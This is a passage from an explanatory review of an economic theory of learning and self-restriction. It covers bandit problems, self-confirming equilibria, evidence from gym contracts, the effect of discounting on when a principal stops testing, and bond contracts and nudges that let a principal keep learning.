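Economists knew of this problem before anyone applied it to self-control. They often describe it as a *two-armed bandit*, after a slot machine with two levers whose average payouts the player doesn't know. The player learns about a lever only by pulling it, and each pull uses a turn he could have spent on the other. Ali's simple model is a bandit of this kind, except that one lever, ordering the activity, has a known payout.

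Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied the idea to a monopolist that does not know how many customers will buy at each price. The seller learns how customers respond to a price by charging it. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* calls Rothschild's paper a classic and credits it with showing that such a seller's problem is often analogous to a two-armed bandit. Rothschild found that a seller choosing from a finite set of prices may never fully learn demand, even if it follows the best possible policy. For example, a shop that tries a high price during an unusually quiet week may sensibly go back to a low price and never find out that the week was unusual.

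Easley and Kiefer's *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (1988) treats the problem more generally. A decision maker controls a partly random process without knowing some of the quantities that govern it. Under general conditions its beliefs converge, but not necessarily on the truth. Complete learning is optimal in some cases, but in others, including a class of examples that Easley and Kiefer construct, the best strategy leaves the decision maker permanently uncertain. A principal who fails to learn has therefore not necessarily chosen badly.

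Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991), in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, studied whether a single decision maker eventually reaches the highest payoff available, first without noise and then with it. They found that the answer depends heavily on local properties of the payoff function, such as smoothness. Smoothness plausibly matters because it means that small experiments put little payoff at risk. A shop that changes its price by 1% loses little if the change is a mistake, and it still learns something about its customers. The principal in the running example cannot make a small change, since it must either give an order or leave the agent completely free.

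Ali says that his work builds particularly on these last two papers. In his model, the decision maker experiments by giving another party some choice. The theory of experimentation explains why the decision maker may stop experimenting too soon, and the difference between binding and freedom explains why the lasting mistakes are all cases of too much binding.

### False beliefs that nothing contradicts

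Such a principal ends up in what game theorists call a *self-confirming equilibrium*, a concept that Fudenberg and Levine developed in 1993. Each player does what is best given its beliefs about the others, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. Unlike in a Nash equilibrium, its beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if it acted differently.

For example, suppose the principal is certain that the agent is bad when it is actually good. The principal orders the activity and it takes place, as expected, so nothing corrects the error. The opposite error would not last, because a principal that was wrongly certain its agent was good would leave the agent free and see it act far less often than expected.

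Ali adapts the concept to his model by requiring that the principal know how each type would behave if it were free. This leaves two kinds of stable outcome. In one, the principal knows the agent's type and chooses the best restrictions for it. In the other, the principal fully binds the agent, and every type it considers possible would behave identically under those restrictions. The principal can be wrong in the second case, but only because it never sees the behaviour that would correct its mistake.

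The equilibrium concept, unlike the learning model, allows a principal to be completely certain of something false. Such a principal would keep the agent bound even if it had a harmless way to test its belief. In the learning model, the principal starts with some probability on every type, so its final belief always includes what Ali calls a "grain of truth". He shows that if the equilibrium concept also requires this, its predictions match the learning model's on when a principal can be sure of reaching the right restrictions.

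An equilibrium also describes only where the principal ends up. The learning model can give the chance of getting there, as with the 42% of good agents in the example.

An outsider can't tell from a principal's orders alone whether the agent deserves them. Ali suggests subsidising an alternative for a limited time and seeing whether the principal returns to its old choice afterwards. The short-sighted principal in the example expects to lose 0.014 by freeing the agent for one period at a belief of 0.63, so a subsidy of slightly more than 0.014 would persuade it to try. It would then have a 45% chance of seeing the agent act. If it saw the agent act, its belief would rise to about 0.89 and it would leave the agent free without further subsidy. A lasting change after a temporary payment shows that the principal had not learned enough. Ali mentions temporary subsidies for drug rehabilitation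 as a possible human example. Many people believe the effects of these subsidies outlast the payments.

### Do people restrict themselves too much?

If the model is right about self-control, experienced people should sometimes be stricter with themselves than they need to be. Ali gives the example of a diner who books a table each evening, either at a restaurant that serves only fish or at one that also serves steak. The diner thinks fish is usually the better choice for his health, but on some evenings steak would be worth it. If he orders steak too often in his first few visits to the second restaurant, he may conclude that he can't trust himself and eat only fish from then on. Ali connects this to a view in psychology that obsessions, compulsions and rigid habits arise from a mistaken belief that one would otherwise lose control.

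The best-known evidence appears to point the other way. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) used records of contract choices and daily attendance to follow 7,752 members of three New England health clubs for about three years. At two of the clubs, a monthly contract cost between $70 and $85 without an employer subsidy and renewed automatically until the member cancelled. An annual contract cost ten times the monthly fee and expired after a year. People could also pay $12 for a single visit or $100 for ten.

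Members on a monthly contract of more than $70 averaged 4.3 visits a month and paid more than $17 per visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 per visit. Eighty per cent of them would have paid less for the same visits without the contract. The average loss was about $600 over a membership, out of roughly $1,400 paid to the club.

Users predicted 9.50 visits a month, but actual attendance was 4.17. If the prediction had been right, the contract would have been a good choice, since a monthly fee of $70 to $85 would have come to between $7 and $9 per visit. Members were also slow to leave. On average, 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, which at those fees cost between $160 and $200.

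DellaVigna and Malmendier think the simplest explanation is overconfidence, either about future self-control or about how efficiently people will manage activities that take effort. They consider several alternatives. Someone who knows their willpower is weak might choose a flat fee on purpose, because each further visit then costs nothing. This would explain the high price per visit but not the mistaken predictions. Pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings, though again not the predictions.

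In the terms of the model, these people trusted their later selves too much. Ali replies that his theory rules out such trust only in the long run. People may start out optimistic and learn slowly, and those in the sample were first-time customers of the clubs. They may also have had a good reason to delay cancelling, since a member who is still learning how often he will go can benefit from keeping the contract a little longer, even if he doesn't overestimate himself. This option is worth more to a patient person, so patience can look like overconfidence. Ali gives a similar account of Shui and Ausubel's finding that people accepted credit cards with a very low interest rate for a short introductory period when a higher rate for a longer period might have suited them better.

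The reply is convincing about the choice of contract, which people make before they have any experience. It is less convincing for the final months, when members paid but never went. By then, each day without a visit gave them more evidence about their own behaviour, and keeping the option to return seems a weak reason to pay about $80 a month when a single visit cost $12.

How a contract ends may matter more than this exchange suggests. DellaVigna and Malmendier found that average attendance on annual contracts was 27% higher in the second year, which they attribute to learning and to infrequent visitors dropping out. On monthly contracts, average attendance fell over time. Monthly members were also 17% more likely to stay enrolled beyond a year, although they had paid extra for the right to leave. Their contracts renewed automatically, whereas annual members had to decide again. Ali's model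 leaves out this kind of inertia because the principal chooses its restrictions afresh in every period.

Attendance records are also limited as evidence about excessive strictness. They show how far people fall short when they are free to stay at home, but not whether someone living under a strict rule would have behaved well without it, because that person leaves no record of free choices.

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, avoided this problem in a laboratory experiment. Her subjects did a tedious task for pay. The temptation was a sensational personal story from someone else in the room, which they could give up some of their earnings to read. Before the task, they ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, a choice whether to read it, and receiving it for certain. A random procedure then decided which arrangement each person got,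 so some people faced a choice they had wanted to rule out, and Toussaert could observe what they did.

Between 23% and 36% of the subjects, depending on how strictly they were classified, ranked having no access to the story first, having a free choice second, and receiving the story last. Almost all of them predicted they would resist reading it if they had the choice. When they faced that choice, only one of them read the story, compared with more than 20% of the other subjects. Only 2.5% of subjects had the preferences predicted by standard models of inconsistent planning, in which people restrict themselves because they expect to give in.

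These people had not underestimated themselves, though an observer who saw only their behaviour might think they had restricted themselves too much, since they wanted to remove an option they could be trusted with. Toussaert's explanation is that they wanted to save the effort of resisting temptation. People performed worse on the task when they had access to the story, which she takes as suggestive evidence that resisting takes effort. So to prove that a person with an unnecessarily strict rule has stopped learning too soon, one would also have to show that his belief about himself was wrong. The experiment does not test the long-run prediction, because Toussaert observed people in a single setting and not over years of experience.

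Inferring overconfidence from a lack of restrictions is no safer. Christensen (2018), in *Time-Inconsistency, Commitment, and Learning*, models a person who can agree in advance to pay a fee if he fails to complete a task. She finds that such agreements are rarely worthwhile, even for someone who understands his own weakness perfectly and can set the fee at any level for free. If the task is usually not worth doing, a fee large enough to guarantee that he completes it makes him worse off. A smaller fee leaves him some choice, but he will sometimes have to pay it.

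Another of Christensen's models challenges the claim that excessive trust corrects itself. In each period, a person can learn about his own future self-control at a cost. Someone who discounts at a constant rate learns whenever it is beneficial, but someone who gives extra weight to the present may keep putting it off. Suppose learning takes effort worth 1 and brings later benefits worth 3, or 2.9 if he waits a day, and he gives half weight to everything after today. Learning today is worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 to him, while learning tomorrow is worth half of 1.9, or 0.95. So he puts it off until tomorrow, when he makes the same comparison again. Christensen shows that he may procrastinate even when learning costs nothing, if it takes time and his future selves will disagree with one another.

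Ali's principal avoids this problem because it discounts the future at a constant rate and learns about a free agent without doing anything further. Christensen's model is theoretical and does not measure how common such procrastination is, but it would explain how someone could keep making plans that fail without ever concluding that he needs stricter rules.

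## How impatience affects learning

The short-sighted principal in the running example binds the agent after a single refusal, because it considers only what the next period will bring. A principal that also cares about later periods may prefer to go on testing. How long it continues depends on its discount factor, δ. (The agent's own patience plays no part yet, since this agent ignores the effect of its behaviour on later restrictions.)

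### What one more test is worth

After the first refusal, the principal believes with probability 0.63 that the agent is good. Leaving the agent free for one more period lowers the principal's expected payoff in that period by 0.014. The agent acts with probability 0.45, which would raise the belief to 0.89, and the principal would then earn about 0.025 more per period by leaving the agent free than by giving orders. If the agent refuses again, the principal can go back to giving orders. The extra period of freedom therefore raises the principal's expected payoff in every later period by 0.45 × 0.025, or about 0.011.

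A payoff of 1 in every period from the next one onwards is worth δ ÷ (1 − δ) today. This is 1 at δ = 0.5, 9 at δ = 0.9 and 99 at δ = 0.99. The expected benefit of the test is therefore about 0.011, 0.10 or 1.1, while the loss from running it is 0.014 in each case. The benefit exceeds the loss when δ is above about 0.56, even if the principal makes a permanent decision straight afterwards.

The discount factor, δ, applies to the time between one decision and the next, so a principal that decides more often has a higher δ. Suppose a principal values a payoff a year away at 90% of the same payoff today. Its δ is 0.9 if it decides once a year and about 0.998 if it decides every week. With weekly decisions it will put up with many more refusals, even though it discounts a year's delay by the same amount.

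### How far patience lowers the cutoff

The principal leaves the agent free as long as its belief is at or above a cutoff. An optimistic assumption gives a limit on how low this cutoff can be. Suppose that a single free period would reveal the agent's type for certain. Let G be the gain per period from leaving a good agent free (about 0.043) and L the loss per period from leaving a bad one free (about 0.112). If the agent is good, the principal leaves it free for ever and gains G ÷ (1 − δ) in total. If it is bad, the principal loses L once and then gives orders. With belief μ, the test is worthwhile if

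μ × G ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ (1 − μ) × L

which is the same as

odds of the good type ≥ (1 − δ) × L ÷ G

At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the principal's belief must be at least about 0.21 (odds of 0.26). At δ = 0.99, it must be at least about 0.026 (odds of 0.026). These bounds assume that one observation reveals much more than it really does, so the true cutoff is higher, though still below 0.724, the cutoff for a principal that ignores the future.

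The exact cutoff depends on how long the principal would go on testing. Consider a principal whose belief is exactly at the cutoff, so that it is indifferent between an order and a test. If it tests, it leaves the agent free until the belief drops below the cutoff. Its expected gain from a good agent must then equal its expected loss from a bad one, which gives

cutoff odds = (L ÷ G) × (discounted free periods with a bad agent ÷ discounted free periods with a good agent)

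where both quantities are averages. At δ = 0.9, they are about 1.34 and 5.93 periods, so the cutoff odds are 0.60. At δ = 0.99, they are about 1.46 and 52.8, and the cutoff odds are 0.073. A bad agent soon gives itself away, so the number of periods the principal wastes on it never exceeds about 1.5, however patient the principal is. The number of periods it can enjoy with a good agent grows without limit as δ approaches 1. The cutoff therefore falls towards 0.

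The table applies these calculations to a principal that starts with a belief of 0.80. The figures depend on the numbers chosen for this example.

| Discount factor | Lowest possible cutoff | Actual cutoff | Good agents bound for ever | Average free periods for a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.724 | 0.724 | 42% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 42% | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 8% | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.026 | 0.068 | 1.3% | 8.4 |

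A little patience may make no difference. At δ = 0.5, the cutoff is lower than at δ = 0, but the belief after one refusal is 0.63, which is still below the cutoff. The principal therefore binds about as many good agents as it would if it ignored the future. If the agent refuses from the start, the principal stops testing after three refusals in a row at δ = 0.9 and after five at δ = 0.99.

Patience also increases the losses from bad agents. At δ = 0.99, a bad agent stays free for about 8.4 periods on average, five times as long as under a short-sighted principal. The patient principal accepts these extra losses because it may keep a good agent for hundreds of periods.

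### Limits on the chance of error

The percentages of wrongly bound agents come from adding up every history that ends in binding. Two simpler calculations give a minimum and a maximum for these percentages and show how they depend on patience and on the principal's initial belief.

The lowest possible cutoff gives the minimum share of good agents that the principal wrongly binds. If the initial odds that the agent is good are 4 to 1, four refusals in a row reduce them to 0.14. A principal with δ = 0.9 would need odds of at least 0.26 to leave the agent unbound, even for a perfectly informative test, so it must have bound the agent by then. A good agent begins with four refusals with probability 0.37⁴, so the principal wrongly binds at least about 1.9% of good agents. At δ = 0.99, six refusals are enough to require binding, and the minimum is about 0.26%.

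The maximum comes from Ville's inequality, a result in probability theory about martingales, the quantities that have no tendency to rise or fall on average. If a martingale is never negative and starts at m, the chance that it ever reaches a higher level M is at most m ÷ M. When the agent is good, the odds that it is *bad* are a martingale. They start at 1 ÷ (prior odds of the good type), and the principal binds the agent once they rise above 1 ÷ (cutoff odds). It follows that

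chance of ever binding a good agent ≤ cutoff odds ÷ prior odds

For a principal that starts at odds of 4 to 1, the maximum error is about 15% at δ = 0.9 and 1.8% at δ = 0.99. The inequality holds for any kind of observation, as long as the principal knows how often each type produces it. Confidence can also make up for impatience, because a principal that starts at 40 to 1 has a tenth of the maximum error of one that starts at 4 to 1 with the same cutoff.

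Neither calculation protects a principal that has a wrong model of the noise, and patience only prolongs its mistake.

### What perfect patience achieves

Ali proves a general version of this result as his Theorem 4. As δ approaches 1, the principal's payoff approaches what it would earn if it knew the agent's type. In symbols,

lim (δ → 1) V(μ₀; δ) = average of π*(θ) over the principal's initial beliefs

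Here π*(θ) is the best payoff per period with an agent of known type θ, and μ₀ is the initial belief. V is now an average payoff per period, with earlier periods weighted more heavily, so it doesn't grow just because the principal cares about more periods.

In the example, a fully informed principal would earn 0.243 from a good agent and 0.200 from a bad one. With an 80% chance of a good agent, the average is 0.234. A principal that must learn the agent's type averages about 0.212 at δ = 0, 0.224 at δ = 0.9 and 0.232 at δ = 0.99.

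The theorem covers much more complex problems than the example, including some in which the principal can choose from infinitely many restrictions. Ali's proof follows two steps that Aghion and colleagues used for experimentation in general. The first step replaces the infinite set of restrictions with a finite list. Suppose a bank can set any limit up to $100,000 on the loans an employee may approve. If a small change in the limit has only a small effect on the bank's payoff, the bank can consider only limits in steps of $1,000 and lose very little, whatever the employee is like.

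In the second step, the principal tries every restriction on the list many times. It estimates each restriction's payoff from the agent's behaviour and uses the best one from then on. With enough trials, the estimates are almost certainly close to the truth. The trials may lower the principal's payoff, but their number, n, is fixed in advance, and they carry a share 1 − δⁿ of the total weight. For 20 trials, this share is 18% at δ = 0.99 and 2% at δ = 0.999, and it approaches 0 as δ approaches 1. The principal's best strategy must do at least as well as this crude plan, so its payoff also approaches what a fully informed principal would get.

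The crude plan is useful for the proof but would be impractical for a real bank. Testing 101 loan limits 200 times each takes 20,200 decisions. For the trials to carry less than 1% of the total weight, δ would have to be above about 0.9999995. A better plan would need far fewer trials, because it would use an employee's behaviour under one limit to help predict his behaviour under others.

### What the theorem leaves open

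The theorem describes the limit as δ approaches 1, so it does not rule out permanent mistakes by a principal with a fixed δ below 1. In the example, a principal with δ = 0.99 still binds 1.3% of good agents for ever, and would bind more if it had started with less confidence.

How patient a principal must be to test the agent depends on its initial belief. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the agent is good, it will not test the agent unless δ is at least 0.9996. Enough patience would make a test worthwhile for any principal that is not already certain about the agent. But at any fixed δ below 1, a sufficiently pessimistic principal will not test. Ali's Theorem 3 establishes this last result for a broad class of problems in which the principal cannot control the worst agents without also taking all choice away from some better ones.

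The theorem also gives no limit on how long learning can take. The number of trials needed depends on how different the types are and how noisy the observations are. With the unreliable records described earlier, the principal needed about eight times as many trials. A patient principal may do badly for years before earning, on average, almost as much as a fully informed one.

Large early losses have little effect on this average if they are bounded and the principal can continue afterwards. The proof does not apply to a principal that could be ruined during the trials.

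Discounting also affects bandit problems more generally. The best strategy in the standard discounted problem is always to choose the option with the highest Gittins index, a score that reflects both the option's expected payoff and the value of learning more about it. Brezzi and Lai extended Rothschild's result in 2000 by proving that this rule can lead to incomplete learning when the player discounts the future. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, nevertheless lists as a myth the belief that the rule leads to incomplete learning. Kelly had shown in 1981, however, that learning is complete under the version of the rule for a player that does not discount.

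### Good news, bad news and other principals

The harm from impatience also depends on the kind of evidence the agent produces. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) surveys models in which a player chooses between a safe option and a risky one of unknown quality. Evidence arrives as occasional events, and a single event reveals whether the risky option is good, because breakthroughs come only from good options and breakdowns only from bad ones.

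If breakthroughs are the more frequent kind of event, the player becomes steadily more pessimistic during a quiet period and stops unless a breakthrough arrives in time. Suppose a principal frees an agent in the hope of an outstanding result, which a good agent produces once every ten months on average. If the principal gives up after a year without one, it will reject about 30% of good agents, compared with less than 3% if it waits three years.

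If breakdowns are more frequent, a quiet period is reassuring, and the player continues for ever unless a breakdown occurs. A good agent never causes one, so it stays free once the principal gives it a chance. Impatience then affects only whether the principal gives it that chance. The running example falls between these two cases, because either type may act or refuse, so no single observation reveals the agent's type.

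Several impatient principals may learn no more than one would, even if they oversee similar agents and can see one another's results. As Hörner and Skrzypacz explain, each would rather the others did the testing. When breakthroughs are the main evidence and all the players follow the same strategy, based only on their shared belief, they experiment no more in total than a single player would, and they take longer to do it. Each is still better off than a single player, because each does only part of the testing.

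With breakdowns, players have an additional reason to experiment, because if one player's trial produces no breakdown, the others may be encouraged to join in. They are willing to start with less optimism than a single player would need, but they still experiment too little.

Principals that agreed to cooperate could do much better. Suppose ten of them, each with δ = 0.5, oversee agents of the same unknown type, and that one free period with one agent would reveal the type to all ten. If they pool their gains and losses, the test is worthwhile at any belief above about 0.19, compared with 0.57 for a principal acting alone.

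### Telling patience from naivety

A patient principal may leave an agent free even though it thinks the agent is probably bad. At δ = 0.99, for instance, it continues testing when its belief that the agent is good is only 0.10. Ali concludes that it would be difficult to tell such a principal from a naive one, which fails to notice how often the agent refuses, from a short run of choices alone.

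In the example, a patient principal starts with a belief of 0.80 and has δ = 0.99, while an overconfident one starts with a belief of 0.99 and ignores the future. They make the same choice in each of the first ten periods, whatever the agent does. For instance, both bind the agent if it refuses five times in a row at the start. Their choices first differ in the eleventh period, if the agent has acted twice and refused eight times. The overconfident principal then binds the agent, while the patient one continues to test it.

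Asking the principals what they expect would make it easier to tell the patient one from the overconfident one. After four refusals, the patient principal puts the chance that the agent acts next time at about 20%, and the overconfident one puts it at about 52%. For the same reason, the gym members' inflated predictions are stronger evidence of overconfidence than their slowness to cancel.

An outsider may also find it hard to measure how much a principal is experimenting. In the example, the principal can experiment more only by leaving the agent free for longer. When the principal can also vary how much freedom to grant, Ali notes that a more patient principal might extend the trial or allow more freedom in each period, and in general the theory does not determine which.

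### Paying for another test

If impatience has stopped the learning, an outside party can restart it by paying the principal to run another test. The effects can last long after the payment ends, because the principal keeps what it learns.

A short-sighted principal that has just bound the agent after one refusal needs a subsidy of slightly more than 0.014 to free it for one period. A good agent acts in that period with probability 0.63, and if it does, the principal leaves it free without further subsidy. The principal may bind the agent again after later refusals, but in about 81% of cases this never happens. One subsidised period therefore permanently frees about half of the good agents in this position (0.63 × 0.81 = 0.51).

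The subsidy does limited harm if the agent is bad. A bad agent refuses with probability 0.86, in which case the principal immediately returns to giving orders. If it acts instead, the principal leaves it free for about three more periods on average before binding it again.

The more often the agent has refused, the larger the payment must be. The principal would need about 0.046 to try again after two refusals and about 0.075 after three. The chance of changing the principal's mind also falls, because after three refusals a single action no longer raises its belief above the cutoff. An outside party that wanted to free good agents would do best to pay early or to support several tests in a row.

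To support his example of drug rehabilitation, Ali cites a 2005 randomised trial by Kaper and colleagues, which tested the effect of reimbursing smokers for treatment to help them quit. A lasting effect fits his theory but does not confirm it, because someone who has given up smoking for several months may have discovered that he has more self-control than he thought, or he may simply crave cigarettes less. In Ali's model, only the first explanation is possible, because the agent's type never changes. To tell the two apart, one would have to find out whether the person's beliefs about himself had changed, as well as his behaviour.

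## Partial restrictions and incentives that let learning continue

The principal in the running example stops learning because its only protection against a bad agent is an order. A subsidy can restart the learning, but somebody has to pay it. Ali shows that some partial restrictions make the subsidy unnecessary, because they protect the principal while leaving it behaviour to observe.

### Bond contracts

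The simplest of these is a bond contract. At the start of a period, the principal pays a deposit to an outside party. The principal gets back a prize x if the agent acts and nothing if the agent refuses. For example, someone who wants to exercise could leave money with a friend each week and get it back only if he goes to the gym. Ali assumes that the agent values the prize in full, so the agent acts when the cost is below θb + x instead of θb.

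The principal wants the activity whenever the cost is below b, so the ideal prize makes up exactly the part of the benefit that the agent ignores:

x = (1 − θ) × b

With b = 0.7, the ideal prize is 0.56 for the bad type and 0.07 for the good type.

| | Bad type | Good type |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal prize | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Deposit that equals the average refund | 0.392 | 0.049 |
| Probability of acting at a prize of 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
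| Probability of acting at a prize of 0.56 | 0.70 | 1 |

With the ideal prize, either type acts exactly when the principal wants it to, and the principal earns 0.245 per period, compared with 0.200 under an order.

A principal that doesn't know the agent's type can't be sure of choosing the ideal prize, but it can still earn more from a contract than from an order. Suppose one refusal has lowered its belief that the agent is good to 0.63, and it offers a prize of 0.56 with a deposit equal to the refund it expects. A good agent then always acts, so the principal earns 0.200, the same as from an order. A bad agent acts only when the principal would want it to, so the principal earns 0.245. The principal therefore expects to earn about 0.217, and prefers the contract to an order even if it ignores the future.

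The contract also produces evidence, because only a bad agent ever refuses a prize of 0.56, so a single refusal identifies it. A bad agent takes 3.3 periods on average to refuse. If the agent acts ten times in a row, which a bad agent would do only 2.8% of the time, the principal's belief that the agent is good rises from 0.63 to about 0.98. The principal can then lower the prize towards 0.07, where the two types still behave differently. Because the principal never has a reason to give an order, its belief converges on the truth with probability 1. Without the contract, the short-sighted principal bound 42% of good agents for ever.

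A prize of 0.07 is too small for an agent that turns out to be bad. The agent refuses in 79% of periods, and the principal loses its deposit each time. John describes a similar pattern in *When Commitment Fails*, where people who only partly understand their weakness adopt weak commitments and then default. People who understand it fully are more cautious about committing, but they choose contracts that work better. In Ali's model, such losses are temporary, because each lost deposit is evidence that the prize should be larger.

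The contract must also be cheap. If the outside party charged more than 0.045 per period, an order would again be the best way to deal with a bad agent. Even a fee of 0.03 can stop the learning, depending on what the principal believes about the agent. With that fee, a short-sighted principal that is 70% sure the agent is good would earn at most 0.190 from any bond contract, compared with 0.196 from leaving the agent free and 0.200 from an order, so it would give the order.

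### Menus and nudges

Ali's general model has two kinds of restriction. A *menu* is the set of actions the agent may choose from. A *nudge* is an incentive that makes the agent more willing to take higher actions without removing any option. The term covers bond contracts, promises that carry a penalty if broken, and the effort of resisting temptation.

Ali proves his results for two classes of model. In the first, the agent either acts or does not, and the principal can use nudges as well as menus. In the second, the agent chooses an amount from a continuous range and the principal can use only menus.

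As an example of the second class, suppose a bank's branch manager decides how much to set aside against bad loans. The risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the bank wants the reserve to equal the risk. The manager sees the risk but prefers a reserve that is lower by a fixed amount, which the bank does not know. The bank's loss is the square of the difference between the reserve and the risk. If the bank has to dictate a single reserve, its best choice is 0.5, which gives an average loss of 0.083.

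The bank could instead set 0.5 as a minimum. A manager with a gap of 0.6 never wants to set aside more than 0.4, so he always chooses the minimum and the bank's average loss stays at 0.083. A manager with a gap of 0.2 goes above the minimum whenever the risk exceeds 0.7, which reduces the average loss to 0.056. The first time the bank sees a reserve above 0.5, it knows that the gap is less than 0.5 and can consider a lower minimum. If the bank knew the gap was 0.2, the best minimum would be 0.2, and the average loss would be 0.029.

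The bond contract protects the principal with an incentive rather than a minimum. A strong incentive takes all choice away from good agents first, because they need the least encouragement, while a minimum does this to the worst agents first.

### Full commitment distinguishability

*Full commitment distinguishability* (FCD) is Ali's condition for restrictions that let the principal keep learning. It requires that the principal be able to fully bind the types that warrant it while leaving some choice to a type that does not.

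To state the condition in symbols, let â be the best action if the principal has to prescribe the same one in all circumstances, and let π̂ be its average payoff. As before, π*(θ) is the best payoff with an agent of known type θ. Two sets are then needed:

- Θ̂ is the set of types for which π*(θ) = π̂, so that a fully informed principal could do no better than full binding.
- Ĉ(θ) is the set of restrictions under which type θ takes the action â in every circumstance, apart from circumstances with probability 0.

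FCD holds if, for almost every type θ̂ in Θ̂ and every type θ outside it,

Ĉ(θ̂) is not a subset of Ĉ(θ)

This means at least one restriction fully binds θ̂ without fully binding θ. The condition fails in the original running example, where only an order fully binds the bad type, and it also binds the good type. With the bond contract, no type warrants full binding, so Θ̂ is empty and the condition holds automatically. It also holds for the bank, because a minimum of 0.5 fully binds the managers who warrant full binding, those with a gap of at least one half, but leaves every other manager some choice.

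An economist can check FCD by working out what a principal would do with each known type. This is much easier than working out how a principal with uncertain beliefs would behave over time.

### How an extra option can destroy the condition

Ali illustrates FCD with three examples that differ only in the nudges available. The benefit is b = 3/4, the cost is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent's type θ lies anywhere between 0 and 1/2. With a nudge η, the agent acts when the cost is below θb + η. Ordering the activity earns 0.25.

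| Nudges available, besides none | Types that warrant full binding | Does FCD hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from 3/8 to 3/4 | None | Yes |
| Everything from 3/4 to 1 | 1/3 to 1/2 | Yes |
| 3/16, and everything from 3/4 to 1 | 1/3 to 5/12 | No |

In the first example, the principal has the ideal nudge for every type, so it never wants to bind an agent fully.

In the second example, the weakest available nudge is 3/4. This is ideal for type 0 but too strong for all the others, and it makes types above 1/3 act whatever the cost. The principal would like to leave these types some choice, but they would act too rarely without a nudge, so it does best to bind them fully, even though they are the best agents. FCD still holds, because a nudge of 3/4 leaves some choice to every type below 1/3.

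The third example adds a weak nudge of 3/16. The principal prefers this nudge for types above 5/12, because they now act often enough without acting every time. Types between 1/3 and 5/12 would still act too rarely, so the principal still prefers to bind them fully. But any nudge strong enough to make these types always act also makes the types above 5/12 always act, so the principal can no longer bind only the types that warrant it.

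For instance, suppose only types 0.40 and 0.48 are possible. Compared with full binding, the weak nudge lowers the principal's payoff by 0.003 per period if the type is 0.40 and raises it by 0.011 if the type is 0.48. A short-sighted principal will use the weak nudge only if it thinks there is at least a 23% chance that the type is 0.48. If it starts out more pessimistic, it binds the agent and learns nothing.

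The extra option does not make the principal worse off, since the principal can always ignore it. It raises the payoff a fully informed principal could earn, but a principal that has to learn the type may never reach that payoff. Ali shows that in yes-or-no problems, FCD holds only if every type better than one that warrants full binding also warrants it, apart from exceptions with probability 0.

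### Why learning succeeds under the condition

If FCD holds, learning is adequate in both classes of model, for every discount factor and every initial belief that Ali allows (Theorem 2). Ali proves this by ruling out every other way learning could end.

As in the simple model, the principal's belief eventually settles, and the settled belief must still include the agent's true type. For this to hold, Ali has to assume that the principal starts by giving positive weight to the whole range of possible types and correctly interprets what it observes.

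Once the principal's belief has settled, all the types the principal still considers possible must behave identically under the restrictions in use, because any difference would keep moving the belief. This step relies on the types having a strict order and on the agent being myopic, so that its behaviour under a given restriction depends only on its type and the circumstances. If the agent has a choice, a better type takes the higher action in more circumstances, and a long record reveals the difference. So either one type remains, or the restrictions leave all the remaining types only one action.

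When the principal has nothing left to learn, it chooses whatever gives the highest payoff in the current period. If it restricts every remaining type to one action, that action must be â, which gives a payoff of π̂. Ali assumes that the restrictions hold, so an agent with one permitted action takes it.

Suppose that one of the remaining types does not warrant full binding. FCD then provides a looser restriction that yields at least π̂ with every remaining type and more than π̂ with some of them. The principal would have chosen that restriction, so its belief could not have settled there. The principal therefore either knows the agent's type or is fully binding an agent that warrants it.

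For the bank's minimum, the last step depends on knowing which way the manager is biased. A manager who always wants lower reserves than the bank will go above 0.5 only when the bank would want him to. In yes-or-no problems, Ali's proof uses the ranking of the types instead. If the principal chooses a nudge that suits the worst remaining type, better types will act more often. At worst they will always act, which leaves the principal as well off as an order would. This is why a prize of 0.56 was safe in the running example.

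This argument holds even if the principal doesn't value the future. Ali points out that a principal that never experiments on purpose can still end up with the right restrictions, because the restrictions that work best now also produce the evidence it learns from.

The theorem also holds if the principal learns nothing about past circumstances, such as the cost of the activity on a given day. But it assumes that the principal sees the agent's actions correctly. If 30% of records were wrong in the running example, a good agent offered a prize of 0.56 would appear to act 70% of the time and a bad one 58%. The principal could no longer identify the bad type from a single recorded refusal, but could still do so from the long-run share of recorded actions.

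### What happens when the condition fails

If FCD fails, then for every discount factor below 1 there is a range of initial beliefs from which learning is inadequate (Theorem 3). Ali proves this for yes-or-no problems and for continuous problems in which the principal can permit either any interval of amounts or any set of amounts, but not for every collection of menus.

The proof uses a pessimistic principal. Suppose the principal is nearly certain that the agent belongs to a group of types that warrant full binding, and that any restriction loose enough to reveal a better type would make the principal lose at least some fixed amount if the agent is in this group. The less likely a better type is, the less the principal can expect to gain from a looser restriction. When that probability is low enough, the expected gain is smaller than the loss, so the principal chooses full binding. Under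 full binding, better types behave just like the bad ones, so the principal has no reason to change its mind later.

An optimistic principal may leave the agent enough choice to reveal its type, so the theorem does not mean that every principal fails to learn.

FCD can fail even when a minimum is available. In the example, the bank faced only managers who would sometimes go above 0.5 and managers who should always be held to it. With different risks or preferences, a manager might never want to go above 0.5 but still lower his reserves sensibly when the risk is small. A minimum of 0.5 would bind him just as tightly as it binds a bad manager, so the bank could tell them apart only by lowering the minimum, which would harm the bank if he turned out to be bad.

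Ali also concludes that if an experienced principal strictly prefers a partial restriction to any full one, outside observers can infer that the principal has learned adequately, because it continues to see how the agent uses its freedom. Observers are left uncertain only when the principal fully binds the agent.

### Saving money and using willpower

Ali applies the condition to two standard problems in self-control research. In the first, a person wants to save, but his later self is tempted to spend. At the start of each period, the Planner can put part of his wealth into illiquid assets, which the Doer cannot spend during that period. The Doer then finds out how useful spending would be and chooses how much of the rest to spend.

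If the Planner had to fix the amount of saving in advance, he would save the same fraction of his wealth in every period:

ŝ = δ^(1/σ) × R^((1 − σ)/σ)

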